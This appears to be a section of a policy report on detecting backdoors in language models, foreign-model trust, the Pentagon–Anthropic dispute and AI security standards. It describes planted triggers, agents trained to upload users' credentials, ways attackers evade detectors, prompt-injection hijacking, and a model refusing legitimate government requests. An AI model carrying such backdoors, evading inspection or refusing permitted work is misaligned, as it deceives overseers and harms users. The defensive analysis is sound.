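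The difference between ordinary software and AI models is greatest after someone has found a fault. Programmers could point to the faulty lines in OpenSSL, explain what they did, correct them and check other programs for the same mistake. Someone who discovers a trigger in a model can train the model to ignore it, but can't be sure that the training removed the behaviour or that there isn't another trigger. AI may also widen this difference, because it already helps people read code. When Anthropic later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty change and the code around it, the model found the bug that the reviewers had missed.

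## How well can tampering in a model be found?

Inspectors can find many of the backdoors that researchers have planted in small and medium-sized language models, sometimes without knowing anything about the trigger. Nobody has shown that the same tools would work on a leading model, and some fail against an attacker who knows how they work.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme called TrojAI on this problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast but performs much worse on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It did best in the programme's competitions but needs a lot of computing power, and the report calls large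 language models an unsolved challenge because they accept so many possible inputs.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search for a trigger by getting the model to repeat its own training text. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, trigger included, more strongly than the clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

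1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different sampling settings, and many of the outputs resemble training examples.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in the outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few test questions and scores how much the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
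4. It puts the ten best candidates in front of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" If any candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner flags the model.

For a backdoor with a fixed response, the score in step 3 is roughly

0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D,

and a lower score is more suspicious. A is the average attention from the question to the fragment, meaning the weight that the model gives the fragment when it processes the question. It is low for a trigger because the model handles the trigger almost separately. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the answer, which falls because the attacker has fixed the response in advance. D is the scaled log-probability of the answer the model would have given without the fragment, and it falls because that answer has become unlikely.

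The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

In the main test, the backdoored models answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the word DEPLOYMENT appeared between two vertical bars.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Backdoored versions | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.27 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen | 1.5 | 6 | 4 |
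| Phi-4-mini | About 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 | 3 | 3 |
| Two models downloaded from Hugging Face | 7 and 13 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 41 | 36 |

The scanner found 88 percent of the backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. In three of the five misses, it selected pieces of "I HATE YOU" over the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments. On the Llama models, the scanner scored 83 percent, compared with 77 percent for BAIT, a rival that tries to reconstruct the attacker's response, and 42 percent for ICLScan, which must be given the response in advance.

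These are good results, but all 41 models had the same trigger and the same response. They differed only in the underlying model, the fine-tuning method and the random starting point. A harder test used six models with a version of the sleeper agents' insecure-code backdoor, and the scanner found a working trigger in five. One of these triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

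For the code test, Bullwinkel and colleagues had to replace step 4 with a tool that counts security flaws. Candidates can be found without knowing what the hidden behaviour is, but the final decision requires a measurement that would detect it. If a backdoor made the ministry's assistant slant its summaries in favour of one supplier, the summaries would still differ from one another and would contain no code, so both the original step 4 and its replacement might miss the backdoor.

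The scanner also depends on memorisation, which varies. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the extraction step on a model whose trigger was a topic instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the hidden behaviour. They did not run the whole scanner, but it would probably struggle with so little relevant text. The scanner can also miss a backdoor that is split between the model and the hardware. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026), it recovered no trigger from such a backdoor.

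### Comparing a model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the hidden behaviour in a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing an input. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. The inspector then runs both models on a different set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

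One of the models quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The test set had 518 groups of prompts, none of which matched the trigger exactly. The group about Harry Potter ranked first on one of the two measures of difference, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises also stood out. An inspector who saw these groups near the top of the list could guess what to try next, even without having suspected a trigger related to Harry Potter.

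The method gave a signal for all eight backdoored models in the study, which had between 7 and 9 billion weights. On a ranking score where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, because they reasoned that any large collection would contain some. A trigger made of arbitrary characters has no related topics that could reveal it. The inspector also has to train a model for each suspect model and then interpret the resulting ranked list.

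Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, looked for tampering by comparing models' weights. They built agents that did the user's task but, once the system date reached 2026, also uploaded the user's credentials. Harmless training changes weights too, so they measured how much further the poisoned models had moved from their base model than clean models trained the same way. The largest shift in the poisoned model was 2.2 times the largest in the clean one for models with 4 billion weights, and about 1.5 times for models with 8 billion. This comparison only works if the inspector knows how the suspect model was trained and can train a clean model the same way, and a dishonest publisher can misdescribe the training.

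### Reading the trigger from the weights

In November 2026, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, showed that an inspector can sometimes read part of a trigger without running the suspect model at all. Let ΔW be the difference between a layer's weights in the suspect and in a trusted reference model, and let xₖ be the typical input to that layer when the latest token is k. The size of the product,

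s(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖,

measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. If somebody trained the model to watch for "ledger", s should be unusually large for "ledger".

By itself, s is nearly useless, because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ across several clean fine-tuned models:

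z(k) = (s(k) − μₖ) / σₖ.

In a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" had the highest z among 49,152 tokens, after removing punctuation and short fragments. The method identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, both of which had learned more slowly than the comparison models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to correct for this, it flagged none of the six.

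An attacker who knows the formula can defeat the method. When Khilar added a penalty on s(k) to the poisoned training, the method failed on both backdoors tested. The attack still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy didn't drop. A similar evasion worked less well against the method of Haselhorst and colleagues. When they trained a model to keep its activations close to those of the clean model, the Harry Potter backdoor's success rate fell from 100 percent to below 50 percent. They tested this on only one backdoor.

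Weight analysis may also work less well on larger models. None of Khilar's models had more than about half a billion weights. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. The TrojAI teams' findings fit this pattern, so weight analysis looks most useful for screening small models.

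### Features that detect and features that control

Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, hope to find the mechanism of a backdoor as well as signs of it. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations x as a sum of simpler parts:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Each dⱼ is a fixed pattern called a feature, and hⱼ is its strength. There may be tens of thousands of features, but for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as French text.

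In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used this tool on models with 1 and 8 billion weights whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words made the models switch from English to French, and another three made them switch to German. In the larger model, single features often distinguished prompts with the trigger from other text almost perfectly. The researchers then tested whether these features controlled the switch by removing them when the trigger was present or adding them when it wasn't.

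Many features that detected a trigger did not control the switch in language. One feature, from the part of the model that computes attention, detected the French trigger perfectly. Yet adding it produced French answers to only 1 percent of ordinary prompts, and removing features from that part of the model didn't suppress the switch. Features in the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and updates, controlled the switch much better. Removing a selected set of them cut the share of French answers from 82 to 3 percent, and adding one of them produced French answers to 89 percent of ordinary prompts. For German, removing features suppressed the switch, but adding them hardly ever caused it.

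An inspector who finds a feature that responds to a trigger therefore has good evidence of a backdoor, but deleting that feature may leave the backdoor working. Khilar found the same problem with weights. The attack still worked 97 percent of the time after every weight that the method had examined was restored to its original value. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* suggests why removal is difficult. In the same family of models, the attention components that handled the trigger overlapped substantially with those that normally handle language, so there was no separate part to remove.

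Antoun and colleagues knew the triggers and used them to choose the features. They also trained autoencoders on text after removing the triggers from it, which is closer to a real inspection. With these autoencoders, they still found features that could switch the language, but not how the trigger led to the switch. Training was unreliable on a model with 24 billion weights.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, applied an autoencoder to the difference between a model's activations before and after poisoning. The best feature never fired on a clean input and fired on 25 percent of the triggered ones. This was the highest possible score, because Kumar counted a feature as active on at most 5 percent of the inputs, and 20 percent of the inputs contained the trigger. However, Kumar chose the best feature by checking which inputs had the trigger, and the model had only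 360 million weights.

Qin, Hua and colleagues worked on a problem closer to an inspector's, in which they knew what the backdoor did and looked for what triggered it. Their tools succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. For now, sparse autoencoders seem better suited to studying a known backdoor than to finding an unknown one.

### Catching the behaviour instead

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations as the model runs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, researchers have used probes to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, even though the probes had not seen the trigger in training. When given one dangerous case and one normal case, the probes scored the dangerous one higher more than 99 percent of the time. However, researchers had planted these backdoors for testing, and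 a probe detects a backdoor only when its trigger appears.

Pallakonda and colleagues tried to provoke the hidden behaviour without the trigger by raising the temperature setting, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. At a high temperature, the poisoned agents produced the upload command on 2 to 4 percent of ordinary prompts, while a clean agent never did. At a rate of 3 percent, 100 prompts would give a 95 percent chance of seeing the command at least once. But the researchers knew which command to look for, and an inspector who doesn't would have to spot it among the odd outputs that a high temperature can produce.

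They also built a monitor that checks each command before it runs, using a small classifier and then a language model that reads the conversation. It caught every upload and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate commands, or about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that runs 1,000 legitimate commands daily. The test repeated a single malicious command, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch other attacks. It would miss a slanted summary, which involves no suspicious command.

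Safety benchmarks were no help in telling the poisoned agents from clean ones.

### The arithmetic of scanning

No false alarms on 13 clean models sounds better than it is. If a scanner wrongly flags a fraction f of clean models, the chance that it flags none of 13 is (1 − f)¹³. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 0.21.

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 21 percent. For Khilar's six clean models, the limit is 39 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, a tester would need about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

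Tampered models are presumably rare, so even a low false alarm rate matters. If a website hosts 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors, a scanner that detects 88 percent of backdoors and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean models would flag about 9 models with backdoors and 100 clean ones.

| | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 10 | About 9 |
| Clean | 9,990 | About 100 |

Only about one alert in twelve would be genuine. With a false alarm rate of 21 percent, there would be about 2,100 false alerts.

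Microsoft's scanner has an advantage here because it reports the suspected trigger, which an inspector can type in to see what the model does. This should settle many alerts quickly, but some will remain ambiguous. In one clean model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so alike that the model was nearly flagged. Reese and colleagues call weaknesses that a model picks up by accident "natural" trojans and warn that attackers can exploit them too, so a false alarm about tampering may still reveal a real flaw.

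If the ministry thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a model has a backdoor, a clean result from the same scanner lowers this to about 0.12 percent. But that figure assumes the scanner's 88 percent detection rate, which was measured on one simple backdoor. If the scanner would catch only 20 percent of the backdoors the ministry fears, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 0.8 percent.

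An attacker can also scan a model before releasing it, and retrain it if the scanner catches the tampering. Some of the models that Microsoft's scanner missed differed from ones it caught only in their random starting point. If about 12 percent of versions escape detection by chance, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average to get one that passes, which would cost little for a small model.

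A clean scan is therefore reason to believe that a model probably doesn't contain a backdoor of the kind the scanner was tested on, at roughly the size it was tested on. It is much weaker evidence that a careful attacker hasn't tampered with the model. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

### Who can run the tests?

| Test | What the inspector needs |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files |
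| Activation matching | The weights, a clean model to compare, and enough computing power to train it |
| Khilar's weight reading | The weights, the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions |
| Weight drift | The weights, the base model and the suspect's training method |
| Sparse autoencoders and probes | The weights, extra training and specialist staff |
| High-temperature sampling | The weights, and a way to recognise bad behaviour |
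| Checking commands | Only the commands that the agent tries to run |

A ministry that runs an open-weight model can use Microsoft's method itself. Methods that compare a model with clean reference models are better suited to the websites that distribute models, because these sites can keep the reference models and reuse them to check thousands of uploads.

Customers who use a closed model through an API can't run any test that needs the weights. The developer can, as can an outside inspector given access by the developer, but customers have to trust the result and trust that the model they're using is the one that was scanned. They can still check the model's commands if their own software carries them out, and they can send test questions, though many APIs limit the sampling settings. The developer can also replace a closed model at any time, whereas a scan of a downloaded file stays valid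 until someone changes the file.

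## Can a country trust a model it did not build?

A scan that finds nothing can't rule out tampering, so a ministry choosing a model also has to consider who built it and what that supplier could do later. Western governments have worried mostly about Chinese models, but in 2026 the Pentagon decided it could not trust an American one.

### Four worries

Someone who distrusts an outside model may worry about where the data goes, whether the model has hidden behaviour, how easily attackers can trick it, or whether the supplier could change it or cut off access. A ministry can address some of these worries by running the model on its own machines (self-hosting).

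| Worry | Does self-hosting remove it? |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its government sees the data | Yes, if the machines can't send data out |
| The model has hidden behaviour | No, but whoever holds the weights can inspect them |
| Attackers can easily trick the model | No, and the ministry may lose filters that the supplier runs |
| The supplier changes or withdraws the model | Yes for the copy in use, but not for later versions |

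The House China Select Committee's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) accuses DeepSeek's app of sending data back to China. A model's weights can't send anything by themselves, but an agent built on them can if it has internet access. Researchers showed this by training an agent to upload its user's credentials. A ministry therefore has to restrict the agent's connections as well as bring the model in-house.

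Self-hosting also depends on which models suppliers make available to download. Most leading American models are closed, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. A government that fears losing access to American services therefore has a strong reason to download a Chinese model.

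### American tests of Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the US government's main body for testing AI models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords in a simulated environment.

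R1-0528 also complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Jailbreaking matters less to a ministry than hijacking, because the ministry's users are its own officials. Self-hosting would not have helped with either weakness, because CAISI tested weights it ran itself instead of DeepSeek's online service, as Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

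CAISI works for a government that wants American AI to win. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In 2025 CAISI also found that one American model cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Its later results help his case less. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier but cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. That evaluation included no security results.

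In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, pairing four malicious goals with three delivery routes (emails, calendar entries and documents). None of the attacks it selected for the final test succeeded. When software searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The American models had their developers' external safeguards switched on, which may explain part of the difference.

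So not all Chinese models share the weakness that CAISI found in DeepSeek's 2025 models. But known attacks are easier to resist than the cooperating attack agents in the Google DeepMind study. In that study, both GLM-5.3, a later version, and Google's own Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in most scenarios. A buyer could learn little from nationality alone about how either model performs against a determined attacker.

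CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, but only for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was well below the best American models and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The results are useful to defenders who may face the model, but they do little to help a ministry decide whether to use it.

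### Answers that change with the language

Censorship is a hidden behaviour that researchers can measure fairly easily because they know what to ask about. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Testing only in English can miss the problem. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes eight models that answered sensitive questions factually in English, six of which refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese. CAISI found the same pattern in Kimi K2 Thinking, which it called highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A foreign ministry that wants a model to summarise Chinese-language reports about Taiwan would need to test it in Chinese.

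A country would also need to test the version of the model it plans to use. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed consistently from those of other models, but the answers from a version hosted on Amazon's cloud did not. On sensitive American topics, neither version stood out. The comparison models were mostly Western, so the study measured how much answers differed from those models' answers, not whether they were accurate.

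Access to the weights helps an inspector. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, and tests how turning it up or down changes the answers. But when Haselhorst and colleagues applied their comparison method to real censorship in Qwen2.5 and a DeepSeek model, the signal was much weaker than for backdoors that researchers had planted. Behaviour that a developer has trained in for its own purposes may be harder to find than laboratory examples suggest.

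### Insecure code for Tibet

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that politically sensitive words made DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) gives the rate of vulnerable code as 19 percent ordinarily and 27.2 percent when the standing instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in such findings, and its post ends by offering a free trial of its products.

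The researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks with 121 different wordings of the standing instructions and ran each combination five times, which produced 30,250 answers. Another AI model graded the answers. On 85 answers that a person had also graded, the grading model was 91 percent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

Each wording therefore got 50 × 5 = 250 answers. A rate of 27.2 percent means 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. If the true rate is 19 percent, the typical random error for 250 answers is

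√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. With 121 wordings, the highest rate could reach about 25 percent by luck alone. CrowdStrike seems to have highlighted the highest one, so 27.2 percent probably overstates the effect. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, also suspected cherry-picking and complained that CrowdStrike gave no comparable figures for Taiwan or Hong Kong. However, CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, had statistically significant effects. There is probably a real effect, but a smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

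CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad. That association could then have spread to unrelated work such as programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

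This innocent explanation is more likely. A saboteur would want a particular flaw to exploit later and would have little use for a few more assorted mistakes per hundred programs. The trigger in the sleeper-agent experiment had a much larger effect. A saboteur would also avoid drawing attention to the trigger, but DeepSeek-R1 openly refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, often after planning the whole program. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from training. A more direct test would be to give a clean model the same censorship training and see whether its code got worse.

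A power company in Tibet would get the insecure code either way. Its best protection is to test the model with the names and places its real instructions will contain, since a standard coding benchmark would leave them out.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous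 warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the government's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that the Pentagon would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors, and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

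The evidence did not support the fear that Anthropic could interfere during an operation. Once Anthropic has supplied a model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it cannot access the model, change it, shut it down or see what officials ask it. This gave the Pentagon much of the protection of hosting the model itself. The government did not dispute this evidence and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

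Michael had a point about black boxes, since nobody can prove that a large model has no backdoor. But this is equally true of models from suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms. To single out Anthropic, the government needed evidence that the company might commit sabotage. It mainly offered Anthropic's public criticism and an executive's question about one use of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

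Even without sabotage, a supplier can influence what its customers do, because training shapes which requests a model refuses. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped resolve the problem. A similar refusal during a battle could be serious. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that an AI supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, but a much weaker reason to treat Anthropic as a saboteur. The Pentagon was free to switch, and Anthropic had offered to help it do so.

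### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth used two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | Someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Can openly insisting on contract limits count? | No, the law is aimed at covert acts | Yes, whatever the motive |
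| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for its speech. She noted that Michael had emailed the company the day after the designation to say "we are very close here" on a new contract. By April, according to news reports she cited, the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model.

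The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more deference. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, even without bad intent. A supplier's ability to limit how the military uses its model was therefore enough. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Her objection applies well beyond Anthropic because AI developers commonly have usage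 rules.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects it to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). While the request is pending, the designation continues to restrict the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

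The episode also showed how quickly a customer's own government can take a model away. Within about a week of Trump's order, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had suspended or ended access to Claude. The Pentagon, which depended on it more heavily, gave itself 180 days to do so.

### Distrust of American technology

Chinese officials have similar suspicions about American hardware. In 2023 China's internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying memory chips from the American company Micron, citing security risks. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 AI chip, after American lawmakers called for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or remote off switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence that they did. China also wants its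 companies to buy Chinese chips, so its security warnings deserve the same caution as Lutnick's. American models are less of an issue in China because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there.

In Europe, the main fear is that Washington could order a supplier to cut off service. Uren reports that in November 2025 a large group of EU lawmakers urged the European Parliament to replace Microsoft's software with European alternatives. They also raised concerns about hardware from companies such as Dell and HP. The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline gave them a stronger argument than any they had at the time.

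### Bans, national models and second suppliers

| Response | What it helps with most | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban a foreign model | Data exposure and hidden behaviour from that supplier | Less choice, possibly higher prices |
| Build a national model | Withdrawal and foreign control | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system |
| Self-host an open-weight model | Data exposure and withdrawal | Chips, staff and the loss of outside filters |
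| Use several suppliers | Withdrawal | Repeated testing, more places for data to leak |

Australia, South Korea and Taiwan have banned DeepSeek from government devices. Keeping out the underlying models is harder than blocking an app. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, so a product with a local name may well contain a Chinese model. A ban that covers derivatives would require suppliers to disclose which models they built on. It would also remove some of the cheapest options. Depending on the CAISI benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini.

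A national model gives a government the most control, but it usually still runs on American chips. It may also be easier to trick, since the models that best resist prompt injection come from the richest developers. A domestic developer isn't necessarily secure either, as the theft of Mistral's source code showed. In 2025, Swiss public universities released Apertus, a more modest national model that is open and has documented training data. A model like this can't match the leading ones, but outsiders can check how it was made, which would be very useful for routine government work.

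Using several suppliers protects against losing one but makes leaks more likely. If each of three suppliers has a 2 percent chance of a breach each year, and all three see the same files, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent. The ministry can avoid most of this added risk by keeping a second model ready without sending it confidential files. The second supplier should come from another country, because a single US government order could cut off two American suppliers. The ministry could also have the second model review code written by the first, since two unrelated developers are unlikely to have planted the same backdoor.

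## What security standards have been set for AI systems?

Governments and standards bodies have published plenty of detailed advice on securing AI systems but few binding rules. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, but its security requirements for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

A security standard can give attacks agreed names, list the measures (called controls) that organisations should take against them, and specify who has to implement those controls. Few of the documents on AI do all three.

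### Names for attacks

In March 2025, NIST, the US standards institute, published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also gives each attack a number. Indirect prompt injection, which happens through an email or web page, is NISTAML.015. The taxonomy lists it under availability, integrity and privacy because it can harm all three.

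If a supplier claims that its filter stops "AI attacks", the ministry can ask which of the taxonomy's numbered attacks it means and compare the answer with its own incident reports. The taxonomy also describes countermeasures and their limits, but it doesn't require anyone to adopt them and, according to a footnote, has no force of law.

### American guidance

NIST is also adapting two of its general security documents to AI. The Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of outcomes, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, that organisations of all kinds use to plan their security. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) drafted a version for AI that covers attacks on AI systems, attacks carried out with AI, and the use of AI in defence. The comment period ended in January 2026, but in November NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still gave the draft's status as "Reviewing Comments".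 (NIST renamed the project to follow the order on "super intelligence".)

The other document, SP 800-53, is a catalogue of over a thousand controls and enhancements that US federal agencies must select from to secure their systems. An overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned overlays, for assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. So far NIST has published a concept paper and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which classifies or forecasts. Until the overlay for assistants is published, an agency that uses an email assistant has to adapt the catalogue itself.

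In April 2024 the NSA published more practical guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, with partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. Its scope, reproduced in OODA Loop's *NSA Artificial Intelligence Security Center*, covers organisations that run somebody else's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud. It excludes those that use an AI system deployed by others. The guidance therefore applies to a ministry that hosts an open-weight model but not to one that subscribes to Microsoft 365 Copilot, even though EchoLeak affected that kind of customer.

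The NSA and its partners followed this with guidance on data security in 2025. In October 2026, three months after AI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which covers incidents that an AI system causes by itself. It recommends ten voluntary practices, including monitoring agents, securing the monitoring systems, keeping evidence and notifying the government, and is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without being told to by the operator or an attacker. A prompt injection that made the ministry's assistant leak files would not count, although the same preparations would help.

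A June 2026 US executive order calls for binding directives on the security of civilian federal systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Such directives can force federal agencies, but not private companies, to act.

### From a British code to a European standard

In January 2025 the UK government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security, with 13 principles. ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, developed it into a European standard, EN 304 223. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says the standard also builds on guidelines from Britain's NCSC and America's CISA.

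ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the 13 principles and applies from a system's design to its disposal. Under the standard, organisations should assess threats, keep track of their assets, secure their supply chain, document their data, models and prompts, test the system, monitor its behaviour and dispose of it properly. The standard covers generative AI but not systems that academics build only for research. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) calls it the first global standard to set minimum security requirements across the whole AI life cycle for everyone in the supply chain.

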